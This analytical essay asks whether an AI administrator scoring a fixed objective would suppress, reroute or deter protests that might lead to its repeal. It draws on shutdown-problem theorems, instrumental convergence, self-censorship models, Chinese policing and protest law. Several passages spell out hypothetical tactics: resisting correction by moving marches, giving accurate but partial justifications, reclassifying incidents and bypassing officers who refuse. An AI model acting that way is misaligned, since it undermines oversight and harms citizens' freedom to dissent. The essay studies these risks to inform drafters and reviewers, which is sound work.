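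Gallow explains the bias towards later choices with a game in which an agent can take the day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's. Only one plan takes the first prize and every other plan starts by waiting, so an agent with random desires will probably wait. Repeal would end the administrator's decisions about its network, much as taking a prize ends the game. But Gallow warns that this bias differs from a bias towards self-preservation. Suppose an agent can either play safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. It is more likely to play roulette. He also notes that an agent tends to face more decisions when other deliberating agents are around. A city whose residents march, negotiate and return with new demands may give an administrator more choices than a quiet city would, so this bias could favour toleration.

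Even if there is a bias towards suppression, it may be weak. Gallow observes that people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but are very unlikely to say either. In one of his illustrations, the act that leaves least to chance has a 38 per cent probability of being chosen, against 33 and 29 per cent for the alternatives. Such probabilities are unnecessary when the objective is known, because an administrator that maximises its score will suppress protest if suppression scores 91 and toleration 76, and tolerate it if the scores are reversed.

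### Preferences about being stopped

Another argument starts from an agent's preferences rather than from random goals. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) imagines an agent with a shutdown button that humans control. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it, and each choice gives a different probability that the button will be pressed. Thornley proves that, under six conditions, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent that prefers it pressed will reliably try to cause someone to press it. One condition is that the agent thinks at least one step ahead. Another, called Better Chances, is that an agent that prefers one result to another also prefers a higher probability of the better result.

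In the bus example, the council's repeal of the network corresponds to pressing the button, and suppressing the march corresponds to preventing anyone from pressing it. Any system that maximises an expected score automatically satisfies Better Chances.

The theorem also applies to an administrator that would gain from change. The benefits administrator has a small reason to hinder changes that would make the rules harder to apply, and likewise a small reason to help a campaign for simpler rules, for example by telling claimants about the campaign. An administrator that encourages only the protests that suit it is also interfering with politics, but a reviewer looking only for refused permits would miss this interference.

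Thornley's second theorem suggests that an administrator is unlikely to be indifferent by accident to whether the council intervenes. Suppose an agent looks for facts and always prefers finding more of them, from none up to five, in both a short working life and a long one. If its preferences are consistent and it can compare any two outcomes, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs of a short life and a long one. An administrator that scores outcomes numerically can always compare two of them. As a possible way out, Thornley is exploring agents that cannot compare every pair.

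The first theorem assumes that the agent loses nothing by trying to influence the button. The third allows for a loss and relates it to patience, meaning how much the agent will give up now for later gains. An agent that would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today will also give up today's 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from finding tomorrow's 101, as long as it is indifferent between being shut down already and having one more day on which it finds nothing.

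Patience also strengthens the bus administrator's incentive to suppress protest. The whole 15-point advantage of suppression comes from making a later repeal less likely. If the administrator counted later points at half their value, the advantage would fall to 7.5. If it ignored them, suppression and toleration would score the same. But an administrator that ignored later years would also be bad at planning a bus network. Thornley finds the same trade-off more generally: the patience that makes an agent useful also makes it willing to give up more to influence the shutdown button.

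### From an advantage to an act

Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. He complains that people who say an AI "will be incentivised" to do something often slide from the claim that success would be useful to the claim that the attempt would be worthwhile. In the bus example the attempt is worthwhile, because the score of 91 already accounts for the downsides of suppression. That conclusion is only as reliable as the estimate of those downsides.

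Thorstad divides Bostrom's thesis in a similar way, and adds that an agent will not necessarily pursue something that would help it reach its goal, and that an agent that does pursue it may stop well short of catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He argues that those who claim AI will permanently disempower humanity must show that a wide range of agents would pursue power to that extreme, and that they have not done so.

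The prediction about protest does not depend on the claim that AI would disempower humanity, because an administrator can suppress protest by less extreme means, such as refusing a permit. Thorstad also objects that Turner and colleagues show at most that agents will avoid shutdown, when they needed to show that agents will seek power over people. This objection matters less here, because the prediction is that an administrator would suppress protest to avoid correction.

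Thorstad's point about competing goals is harder to answer. An administrator that cares only about its score has no competing goals, but a real one might run on a language model that has learned a great deal about right and wrong. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to suppose it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. If a deployed administrator has similar scruples, the arithmetic may overstate how readily it would suppress a march.

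This was one conversation about a hypothetical case, and the model only had to say what it would do. Infecting everyone alive is also easy to recognise as monstrous. Human officials lawfully move marches from Saturday afternoon to Tuesday morning, often for good reasons, so a system could do the same to raise its score without violating any scruple it had learned. Thornley has a related doubt about training an agent to dislike tampering with its shutdown button. The agent may learn to avoid only the methods it met in training and still use others, such as misleading arguments, promises, threats or help from other agents. The aversion may also fail when the agent has an unusually large amount to gain.

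Convergence can also provide reasons for good behaviour. Sharadin recalls Kant's argument that people with limited abilities will sometimes need help whatever their goals are, and so have a reason to want a world in which people help one another. A transport administrator similarly needs passengers, and in the bus example a large enough loss of their cooperation made toleration the better choice. Bostrom accepts that serving human welfare may be an agent's best strategy, but he warns against relying on this, because the agent would change its behaviour as soon as something else served its goal better.

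### Power over a city

If every act of suppression gave an administrator more power, and power were useful for almost any goal, a drafter could predict suppression without a detailed calculation. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) examines how far this reasoning goes, defining an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. If one option lets an agent do everything another allows and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the option extends what the agent can do in every direction, such an agent is practically certain to choose it and will accept some risk to get it.

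Real options are rarely related so neatly, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict the choices of agents with unknown goals. To illustrate, suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is equally happy with every outcome but one prefers the first option, which guarantees an outcome it likes, while the second does so with probability 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second option, which gives it that outcome with probability 1/2 instead of 1/3.

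Toleration and suppression are hard to rank by how much power they give the administrator. Suppressing the bus march gives it more control over whether the network survives, while tolerating the march may reveal a fault that it could then repair. We can't tell which gives it more power without knowing its objective. Its score makes the comparison possible, but the prediction then depends on that particular objective rather than on the general claim about power.

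Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Where many parties hold power and seeking more of it is risky, he thinks the thesis may predict little. A city transport administrator that answers to a council, courts and unions is in that situation. An administrator that controlled permits, police and public information across a whole country would be closer to near-absolute power, so the thesis would more strongly support the prediction that it would suppress protest.

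Tarsney also considers when one agent's power comes at another's expense. If a group of friends is ordering pizza and each would go along with anyone's suggestion, each has complete power over the toppings. They become rivals only when they want different things and won't defer. Similarly, the council's power of repeal doesn't harm the administrator while the council is content with the network. Protesters can turn that power into a threat to the score by persuading councillors to want something else.

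### Repealing a policy and changing a mandate

Bostrom and Omohundro both expect a rational agent to protect its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. Their argument depends on the difference between choosing suitable means to an end and choosing ends for good reasons, and the convergence thesis is about means. Giving up a goal does not make an agent fail to take the means required for any goal it has, so judged only on its choice of means, the agent has done nothing irrational.

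One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replied that this was a debate over words. The commenter wrote that the agents to fear are those that want something incompatible with human values in the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder, whatever that kind of wanting is called. The reply does not show that rationality requires an agent to protect its objective, but it has some force against the practical conclusion, because a system built to maximise a score may protect its objective regardless.

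The objection matters for the amendment route only if the mandate itself might change. If the council repeals the bus network, the administrator's objective stays the same and its score falls because journeys become slower. All of the 20-point expected loss in the bus example comes from this kind of repeal, so the comparison between 76 and 91 still holds.

Suppose instead that the march might persuade the council to rewrite the mandate and put access before speed. The administrator would then aim at access, and on the argument of Southan and colleagues, giving up its old aim would not in itself be a failure. But it has to decide on the permit while it still aims at short journeys. If its score counts travel times over the full five years, regardless of who runs the buses or under what rules, refusing the permit protects the score. If the score counts performance only against the mandate in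 force at the time, as it does under the benefits mandate, most of the reason to refuse disappears. A reviewer can usually tell which applies from the wording of the mandate.

### The prediction that remains

An AI administrator that maximises a fixed score has a reason to suppress a protest if the protest would lower the score and effective suppression is possible and would lower it less. Instrumental convergence is a reason to expect these conditions under many objectives, including some that sound harmless, but it does not guarantee any of them. It also does not show that AI administrators in general will suppress protest, because a given system may have other goals or may not maximise its score at all.

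The prediction is strongest for mild measures. Moving or delaying a march lowers the administrator's score only slightly, may provoke less outcry than a ban, and looks enough like ordinary administration that scruples learned in training may not prevent it. Violent repression would usually lower the score more and is easier for a system to recognise as wrong, so the argument gives much less reason to expect it.

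## Policing: surveillance, punishment and self-censorship

Police can shrink a protest without dispersing anyone, because people who expect the police to identify and fine them may stay at home. An administrator that controlled cameras, patrols and penalties would therefore have less visible options than force, and it would need to predict how people respond to each. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) models how people respond to an authority, which could be a government, an employer or a social media platform. The paper does not discuss AI administrators, but its authority has a fixed objective that counts dissent itself as a loss, much as the public-order mandate counts complaints.

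### Speaking out or holding back

In the model, each person has a level of desired dissent, δ, between 0 and 1, and chooses how much dissent to express, *a*, up to that level. On this scale a sarcastic post might be 0.2 and an illegal march 0.8. The authority controls three settings. Tolerance, τ, is the highest level of dissent it leaves unpunished. Surveillance, ν, is the probability that it detects even the mildest act. Stronger acts are easier to notice, so the probability that it detects an act of level *a* is ν + (1 − ν)*a*. Severity, ψ, sets the size of the penalty.

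The authority's utility, summed over everyone it governs, is

U = −α Σ *a* − Σ π

where π is the punishment each person receives, and α, which Daymude and colleagues call adamancy, is how much the authority minds dissent compared with the cost of punishing it. Each person's own utility is β(1 − δ + *a*) − π. The new term, β, is boldness, or how much the person minds holding back compared with being punished.

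Under uniform punishment, the authority imposes the same penalty for every act it sees above its tolerance. Someone who wants to go beyond the tolerated level then has two sensible choices, which are to express everything or to cut back to what the authority allows. She defies the authority only if β is greater than (1 − ν)ψ and her desired dissent is above the threshold

*d* = (βτ + νψ) / (β − (1 − ν)ψ)

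Suppose boldness is 2, tolerance 0.2, surveillance 0.5 and severity 1. The threshold is (0.4 + 0.5) / (2 − 0.5) = 0.6. A woman whose desired dissent is 0.8 gets 2 points from acting on it, minus an expected punishment of 0.9, for a net of 1.1. Cutting back to 0.2 would give her only 0.8, so she defies. A man whose desired dissent is 0.4 would get 1.3 from defying and 1.6 from cutting back, so he censors himself.

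If the authority raises surveillance to 0.9, the threshold becomes (0.4 + 0.9) / (2 − 0.1), or about 0.68. People between 0.6 and 0.68 now drop back to 0.2, although neither the rules nor the penalty has changed.

Lowering tolerance can have the opposite effect. With surveillance at 0.5 again, cutting tolerance from 0.2 to zero lowers the threshold from 0.6 to 0.33. People between those two levels used to settle for mild criticism, but now that only complete silence is safe, they prefer to say everything and take the risk. A ban without the means to enforce it can therefore lead more people to defy it openly.

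The form of the penalty also affects how much people hold back. Under proportional punishment, the penalty grows with the distance between the act and the tolerated level, so going slightly too far brings only a small penalty. At the original settings, nobody with a boldness of 2 would hold back. If the authority raised severity to 3, everyone whose desired dissent was below about 0.27 would still speak freely, and everyone above that level would stop at 0.27. The authority would then see many mild complaints and no strong ones, however angry some people were.

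### Total silence without punishment

Neither dissent nor punishment can be negative, so the authority's best possible score is zero. Daymude and colleagues prove that it can always reach zero by tolerating nothing, seeing everything and threatening a severe enough penalty. Under uniform punishment, the penalty must be at least as large as the highest product of desired dissent and boldness in the population. If everyone had a boldness of 2, a penalty of 2 would be enough to keep everyone silent, and the authority would have nobody to punish.

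The result depends on a score that deducts nothing for surveillance or for threats that nobody tests. Daymude and colleagues also assume that people decide separately and believe the threat. In the model a crowd offers no protection, but real marchers may count on the police being unable to fine them all.

A reviewer cannot treat a low number of arrests as a sign of toleration, because a city that allows every march and a city where nobody dares to march may both report almost none. To tell them apart, the reviewer would have to look at the penalties people face, how much the authority can see, and whether anyone publicly disagrees with it.

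The proof also suggests that a legal limit on the severity of punishment would protect some dissenters even if the authority's objective didn't change. Suppose the law caps severity at 1, and the authority tolerates no dissent and detects all of it. People with a boldness of 2 would still defy the authority if their desired dissent was above 0.5.

### Loosening and then tightening

Real authorities do not know exactly how bold people are, and few could impose the harshest policy overnight. Daymude and colleagues therefore simulated an authority that starts with moderate settings chosen at random. In each round it changes one setting slightly and keeps the change if the combined burden of dissent and punishment does not increase. The main run had 100,000 people, with an average desired dissent of 0.25 and an average boldness of 2.

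The authority began with low tolerance but too little surveillance and severity to enforce it, so people said what they wanted. Harsher penalties would then have meant punishing almost everyone, so the authority raised its tolerance instead, and by about round 250 it allowed all dissent. It later began cutting tolerance in small steps. The first cuts affected only the most outspoken people, who toned down their dissent just enough to stay within the limit, and toned it down a little more with each further cut. Once most people complied, the authority could raise surveillance and severity without having to punish many people. The boldest held out for a while, and punishment peaked at around round 750 before they gave way too. By round 5,000 the authority had suppressed nearly all dissent.

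Daymude and colleagues compare this sequence to the Hundred Flowers Campaign of 1956–57, in which Mao invited criticism and then sent thousands of critics to camps and exile. The comparison is loose, because the simulated authority does not invite criticism in order to punish it and cannot look ahead. That makes the result more troubling for a drafter, because an administrator that adjusted patrols and fines to improve each month's figures could arrive at the same sequence without working out that suppression improves them. Scoring it over a short period weakens the amendment route but would not help here, because dissent lowers this score as soon as it occurs.

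Each round of the simulation represents the time the authority needs to observe dissent and change its policy, which Daymude and colleagues put at days to weeks. At one round a day, 5,000 rounds would take almost 14 years. An automated system that reset its patrols every hour could complete them in about seven months, although people might not notice and react to its changes that quickly.

Daymude and colleagues varied a population's average boldness and desired dissent, running 50 trials of 10,000 rounds for each combination. When average desired dissent was moderate (between 0.05 and 0.35) and people were bold enough, the authority almost never found a policy that suppressed them and ended up tolerating essentially all dissent. Under proportional punishment, the threshold for this was an average boldness of about 1.2. Under uniform punishment, the authority could silence much bolder populations.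 Daymude and colleagues conclude that people who keep dissenting early on, despite threats, may deter an authority from adopting harsher policies.

However, a policy that silences everyone exists for bold populations too. The simulated authority does not find it because it changes policy in small steps and rejects any step that makes things worse at first. An administrator that could plan several steps ahead might accept worse results during a period of mass punishment in order to silence everyone afterwards. Early resistance would then protect people only if the law or the administrator's limited powers prevented it from adopting the harshest policies.

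### Learning from dissent and provoking more of it

In the model, the authority learns nothing useful from dissent. Suppose each unit of dissent revealed faults worth *k* points. The first part of the authority's utility would become −(α − *k*) Σ *a*, and the authority would gain from dissent if *k* were greater than α. In practice, the first few complaints about a bus route are worth much more than the thousandth, so an authority that valued information might allow a little dissent and suppress the rest.

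Each person's boldness also stays the same, so repression can frighten people but cannot make them angry. In the worked example, if raising surveillance to 0.9 also raised boldness from 2 to 2.4, the threshold would return to 0.6 and the authority would have gained nothing. If boldness rose to 3, the threshold would fall to about 0.52 and more people would defy the authority than before.

Daymude and colleagues leave changes in boldness to future work, but report one preliminary attempt to model them, in which people drift towards the average dissent or boldness of their neighbours. Few people start out very bold, so averaging almost always made bold people more cautious. Such influence alone cannot produce a cascade like the one in Leipzig, where the first marchers drew in others.

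Evidence that surveillance and penalties silence people is fairly easy to find. Daymude and colleagues cite one study in which visits to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics fell immediately after the June 2013 revelations about American surveillance, and another in which Twitter users in Hong Kong deleted old posts or restricted their accounts after a new national security law. These examples illustrate self-censorship but don't test the researchers' model of it. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Boldness is key to avoiding self-censorship, model shows*, the researchers lack the data to test the model because nobody can predict what people would have done if there had been no authority.

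The same problem makes backlash hard to measure, and much of the evidence comes from individual cases. In Kyiv on 30 November 2013, riot police beat students camping in the central square, and the next day hundreds of thousands of people protested. Daymude and colleagues mention milder examples. In 2009, a public outcry delayed Green Dam, a Chinese programme to put filtering software on computers. Another outcry delayed Microsoft's Recall feature for Windows. Both products later returned in modified form.

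These cases show that backlash can be large enough to make suppression a worse choice than toleration. They don't show how often this happens, because a crackdown that provokes mass protest is much easier to notice than one that prevents it. They also involved measures the public could see. An administrator that raised the chance of identification by a few percentage points, with no new law and no police charge, would give people less to react to.

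### Officials with unrest targets

Chinese local officials have worked for decades under objectives that count unrest as failure. The petition rankings described earlier were part of a larger system, which *The Rise of the Chinese Security State* (Wang and Minzner, 2015) traces to the Communist Party's reaction to the Tiananmen protests of 1989 and the collapse of communist governments in Eastern Europe. In the early 1990s the central authorities gave unrest more weight in evaluating local officials and raised the rank of police chiefs within the Party.

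Wang and Minzner built a database of national and provincial legal leaders from 1978 to 2013. In the 1980s, the head of a provincial court or prosecution office was as likely as the police chief to chair the Party committee that supervised all three. From the early 1990s, police chiefs came to dominate these posts, and the number held by court presidents and chief prosecutors dropped almost to zero. As the authorities put more weight on stability, they reduced the influence of the officials best placed to object to police methods. A reviewer who looks only at the wording of an AI administrator's objective could miss a similar shift in who supervises it.

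Wang and Minzner found that officials who feared unrest sometimes repressed it and sometimes made concessions to organised groups. The concessions helped petitioners who used the state's own laws and promises to press their claims. An administrator whose objective counts only unrest would choose between paying protesters and detaining them according to which takes fewer resources, so it may compensate people who can cause a lot of trouble and send the police to those who cannot.

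Falsifying the figures was even easier. In the 1980s the police received annual bonuses that depended on how many of their cases they solved. Surveys later in the decade found that large numbers of local police, facing high quotas, failed to report crimes. An AI administrator that both classified incidents and responded to them would have the same opportunity, and it could avoid any obvious lie by making small changes to what it counted as an incident.

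The central government also wanted to learn from petitions. Under Hu Jintao, who led the Party from 2002 to 2012, regulations protected petitioners' rights, but pressure from above pushed local officials to discourage petitioning. The information had to pass through these officials, whose evaluations suffered when it reached the central government.

The central authorities later dropped the petition rankings. If the rankings had driven officials to intercept petitioners, interceptions should have fallen afterwards, but it isn't clear how far they did. In 2015, Wang and Minzner thought the authorities were rethinking their whole approach to stability, but were unsure which direction reform would take. Even without the rankings, officials would still have an incentive to intercept petitioners if unrest harmed their evaluations in other ways. Similarly, an AI administrator would still have an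 incentive to suppress protest if a drafter deleted "complaints" from its mandate but left in "public-order incidents".

### Facial recognition and later unrest

Repression becomes more attractive than concession if technology makes it easier. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether local governments in China buy facial-recognition AI in response to unrest, and whether it works. They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. They matched these with government purchasing records, including 28,023 public-security contracts with facial-recognition firms. They compared each prefecture, an administrative area below the province, with itself over time, allowing for national changes in each quarter.

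When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, its police and other security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, which suggests that officials were responding to it.

Some other local change could have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so Beraja and colleagues also estimated the effect using weather-driven differences in unrest. Thunder or heavy rain affects whether people gather, but is unlikely to affect police software purchases in any other way. These estimates were larger, at about 0.35 to 0.38, but they depend on how the method randomly divides the data. Across 100 random divisions, the median estimate was 0.24, close to that of the simpler comparison, so 0.2 is probably the safer figure.

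Comparing places with more police AI to places with less would not show whether the technology reduced unrest, because places with more unrest buy more of it. The study therefore tested whether weather that favours protest produced less unrest where the police already had more AI. An increase of one standard deviation in the police's accumulated AI contracts reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter. This estimate is only weakly significant in the basic version and somewhat more significant after adjusting for population. Where police had bought AI and high-resolution cameras together, the reduction was more than half.

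AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no significant effect on unrest, so the result probably does not reflect a general preference for technology or better local government. Cameras without facial recognition did not reduce unrest either. In terms of Daymude and colleagues' model, a camera that films an anonymous crowd may add little to surveillance, because the authority can punish only people it can identify.

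The results show no clear backlash. In weather that discouraged protest, prefectures with more police AI did not have significantly more unrest. However, prefectures with more AI and cameras combined had more unrest in average weather. That could be a sign of resentment, but officials could equally have bought both where they expected trouble.

The study concerns human officials who bought a tool, and Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main source of China's political stability. They also cannot tell whether people stayed away out of fear, because the police had already detained the organisers, or for some other reason. Still, the estimates are some evidence that identifying protesters can reduce protest, and an AI administrator that controlled such a system could find the same relationship in its own records.

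### Officers who can refuse

Suppression also depends on the people who carry it out. Wang and Minzner cite research on the Arab uprisings that attributes the survival of Bahrain's monarchy to the loyalty of its security forces, and the fall of the governments in Tunisia and Egypt partly to the army's defection. An authority that expects some of its officers to refuse has to weigh that risk when deciding whether to suppress a protest.

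In the bus example, suppression scored 91 and toleration 76. Suppose the administrator needs police officers to clear the march, and that if they refuse, the march goes ahead and the council repeals the network. The administrator would then get none of the network's 100 points, lose 3 points for suppression and 4 for disruption, and score −7. If the officers refuse with probability *r*, the expected score for suppression is 91 − 98*r*, which falls below toleration's score once *r* passes about 15 per cent. If machines that always obey replaced the officers, *r* would be zero and suppression would score 91 again, even though the objective and the protesters had not changed.

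Smaller acts of refusal also weaken deterrence. An officer who recognises a neighbour at a march may decide not to write the fine. If officers overlooked 40 per cent of the offences that cameras caught, a penalty of 1 would deter only as much as a penalty of 0.6. In the first worked example from Daymude and colleagues' model, the threshold for defiance would fall from 0.6 to about 0.41. A system that matched faces and issued fines automatically would restore the full penalty without any change in the law.

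Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider a more extreme version of this change in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Their argument resembles the one about soldiers and past rebellions in *AGI and Lock-in*, but it also covers civil servants and workers, whom sufficiently advanced AI could also replace with systems loyal to one leader. Strikes and civil disobedience might then fail, because the leader could replace the people taking part.

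Their main concern is a person who wants to seize power, and they assume AI that surpasses top human experts in the relevant fields and robots that can fully replace soldiers. An administrator following its mandate need not be loyal to any leader, but it would benefit in the same way from staff who cannot refuse orders, and it would not need robot soldiers to deny permits, match faces or send fines. Some substitution of AI for human staff has already begun. Beraja and colleagues found that police forces hired fewer officers in the year after they bought facial-recognition AI, and that desk staff made up a larger share of the new recruits.

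Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy critical AI systems from several independent providers, and that developers build systems that follow the law and refuse to help with coups. Such refusals would replace part of the check that officers provide, but they would cover only what the designers had thought to forbid, whereas an officer can object to an order that is lawful but wrong. To preserve this check, a mandate could require a named officer to approve each fine or dispersal order, with time to examine it and no penalty for refusing. If the administrator's score counted refusals as delays, the administrator would gain by sending its orders to the officers who refused least.

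## Permits: refusing, moving and conditioning protest

Permits offer an administrator a less conspicuous way to weaken protest than patrols or fines. Police officers may balk at clearing a square, but few would object to rerouting a march. Almost every march delays somebody, costs money to police and takes up space that other people want to use, so an administrator that would gain from a smaller or more distant march can nearly always give a true reason for restricting it without mentioning the marchers' message.

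### Moving the bus march

Suppose the residents in the bus example apply to march past the council chamber on a Saturday afternoon. The transport administrator could approve the march on condition that it keeps to outlying streets. Rerouting subtracts 2 points from the administrator's score and leaves 2 points of disruption. Fewer councillors and passers-by see the march, so the chance of repeal falls from 20 to 12 per cent.

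| | Tolerate | Move | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the network | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of the measure | 0 | −2 | −3 |
| Disruption | −4 | −2 | −1 |
| Expected loss from repeal | −20 | −12 | −5 |
| **Expected score** | **76** | **84** | **91** |
| Score without the repeal line | 96 | 96 | 96 |

Moving the march scores 84, 8 points more than tolerating it. Refusing the permit scores 91, unless it provokes an outcry that cuts the score to 71. If the probability of that outcry is *q*, refusal has an expected score of 91 − 20*q*, which falls below 84 once *q* exceeds 35 per cent. The administrator would then move the march, as it would if its mandate forbade refusals, and in both cases a reviewer who counted refusals would find none.

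Without the repeal line, all three options score 96. Moving the march saves 2 points of disruption but loses 2 points, so traffic gives the administrator no reason to move it. The whole advantage of doing so comes from making repeal less likely.

The permit file would give a different impression. It would contain the application, a forecast of delays on the requested route, a lower forecast for the outlying route, and a notice approving the march on the second route because this halves the disruption. All of this would be accurate, and the administrator would not have to hide anything, because a notice about traffic doesn't include an estimate of how councillors will vote. A reviewer would need to see the full comparison, or at least the condition's disadvantages as well as its benefits.

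Comparing the march with other events would also help. A charity run with as many people on the same streets would not affect the chance of repeal, so the administrator would gain nothing by moving it. A rally in support of the network might make repeal less likely, so the administrator would gain by giving it the city's most prominent street. Opponents of the network would tend to get worse routes, even though no notice would mention anyone's opinions.

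An administrator that moves a march can also still learn most of what the march would have revealed. Marchers on an outlying street can carry placards about a badly routed bus, and the administrator can read them there. Toleration scored higher than refusal in the earlier comparison if the protest was likely enough to reveal a fault. That advantage mostly disappears when the administrator can move the march instead, because it would hear about the fault either way.

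Timing offers similar opportunities. If the council votes on a Tuesday, the administrator could approve a march for the following Sunday, when traffic is lighter. It could also delay its answer to the organisers until after the vote.

### Leaflets, parades and parks

In *Schneider v. State*, the US Supreme Court (1939) considered the convictions of people who had handed out leaflets in Los Angeles, Milwaukee and Worcester, Massachusetts. All three cities had banned leafleting on the streets for the legitimate aim of preventing litter, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Schneider v. State*. The Worcester leaflets advertised a protest meeting about how the state ran its unemployment insurance. In Milwaukee, police policy was to arrest the person who handed out the leaflets instead of the people who dropped them.

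An administrator scored on clean streets might well adopt the Milwaukee policy, since one arrest can prevent hundreds of dropped leaflets. The Court held that keeping the streets "clean and neat" did not justify forbidding someone from handing literature to a willing recipient. Cities could still punish litterers and stop leafleteers from blocking traffic. The Court also rejected the argument that a city may close a suitable place to speakers because they can speak somewhere else. A drafter can read the ruling as a side constraint, because it let cities pursue clean streets but not by banning leafleting.

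Cities can still manage marches under *Cox v. New Hampshire* (1941), in which the US Supreme Court upheld the convictions of Jehovah's Witnesses who had paraded in Manchester without the licence that state law required. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote for a unanimous Court that local governments could regulate the time, place and manner of a parade if they did not practise "unfair discrimination" among speakers. They could also charge a fee "reasonably adjusted to the occasion" to cover administrative and police expenses.

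An administrator that assigned patrols could influence this fee by deciding how many officers a march needs. If the organisers could not afford the central route, they might ask for the outlying one themselves, and the file would contain no record of a restriction. In 1992 the Court ruled in *Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement* that such fees may not depend on how hostile the audience is likely to be. It would be harder to prove that the administrator had raised a fee because the marchers were likely to persuade the council.

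The fullest account of an acceptable permit scheme comes from *Thomas v. Chicago Park District*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2002. Chicago's park authority required a permit for events of more than 50 people. According to the US Department of Justice's brief in the case, the authority could refuse a permit only on 13 specified grounds, none of which depended on what the participants wanted to express. The authority had 14 days to decide and could extend this by another 14. It had to give written reasons for a refusal and, where feasible, suggest how the applicant could get a permit. Applicants then had seven days to appeal to the authority's general superintendent, and after that could go to a state court.

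The Court found these safeguards sufficient. The applicants, who campaigned to legalise marijuana, had received some permits but not others. They objected that officials who "may" refuse a permit are also free to overlook defects in applications from groups they like. The Court replied that judges could deal with favouritism if a pattern of it appeared. With an AI administrator, a pattern may be the only evidence of suppression, because each individual decision could rest on a permitted ground.

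### The British definition of serious disruption

A rule that allows restrictions only above some level of harm protects protest only as long as that level stays where the legislature set it. In England and Wales, the police can impose conditions on a march, including its route, under *Public Order Act 1986, Section 12*. The main test is whether a senior officer has reasonable grounds to expect serious disorder, serious property damage or "serious disruption to the life of the community". Marchers who ignore a condition that they know or ought to know about commit an offence, and an organiser who does so can go to prison.

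In June 2023 the Home Secretary issued regulations that in typical cases defined "serious" disruption as anything "more than minor", including physical obstruction that hindered everyday activities such as making a journey. Almost any march through a city centre could meet that description. The civil liberties organisation Liberty challenged the regulations in court, arguing that the new wording lowered the threshold for police intervention. The High Court quashed them in *National Council for Civil Liberties v Secretary of State* (2024).

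The government appealed and lost. In *R (National Council for Civil Liberties) v Secretary of State* (2025), the Court of Appeal explained that Parliament had let ministers define "serious disruption", but only within the natural range of the words. "Serious" implies a relatively high threshold and "more than minor" a relatively low one, so the Home Secretary had exceeded her powers. The judges disagreed with the High Court on consultation, holding that she had no duty to consult representatives of protesters after seeking the views of police bodies.

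A similar change to an administrator's threshold could be much harder to notice. Suppose the transport administrator may impose conditions only on marches that cause serious disruption, which the drafters meant as 10 points or more. The residents' march causes 4 points of disruption, so it goes ahead as planned. If the threshold drops to 1 point, the administrator can move the march. Liberty could contest the British change because the Home Secretary had to make it in a published legal text. If an administrator estimated from its own past decisions what counts as serious, the threshold could fall without any document for a court to quash.

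The "more than minor" definition still has no effect in 2026, and the examples in section 12 still refer to "significant delay" and "prolonged disruption". But since 29 June 2026, Parliament has required officers to take into account the cumulative disruption from other marches and assemblies in the same area, even if different people organised them at different times. The officer decides how large the area is.

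The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) attributes the change to a gap in existing law, which did not always cover repeated protests, "each lawful in isolation", that together disrupted a community for a long time. According to the factsheet, the measure concerns the impact of protests, not their content or cause, and any restriction must be necessary and proportionate. The Home Office told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that the thresholds had not changed, because officers already had discretion to consider cumulative disruption.

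The duty can reduce how much disruption any one march may cause before the police can restrict it, although the Home Office is right that the wording of the threshold is the same. In the bus example, suppose two marches about a foreign war have each caused 4 points of disruption in the same month. The residents' march would bring the total to 12, above the threshold of 10, although its own disruption has not changed. If the administrator could also draw the boundary of the area, it could include just enough earlier marches to reach 10. It would have a reason to do this when opponents of the network march, but not when supporters do.

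Critics doubted that the police needed the new power. Human Rights Watch's *New UK Law Includes Stifling New Protest Measures* (2026) points to two opposing demonstrations that brought tens of thousands of people into central London on 16 May and were largely peaceful, even though the new duty was not yet in force. One largely peaceful day is weak evidence about whether repeated marches wear down a neighbourhood, which is the problem the government described. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, criticised protest laws passed in 2022 and 2023 more broadly, saying that several provisions had lowered the threshold for restrictions and left wide discretion.

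Ministers can still propose a new definition, which both Houses of Parliament would have to approve. In Jewish News' *Ministers have failed to act as extremist ideologies move into mainstream*, Sir Mark Rowley, head of London's Metropolitan Police, says protest law is not fit for purpose even after this year's amendments. The Home Secretary received Lord Macdonald's independent review on 29 May, but the government did not publish it before the summer recess, according to the Free Speech Union's *Major policing reforms delayed until Autumn as Labour changes its leader*.

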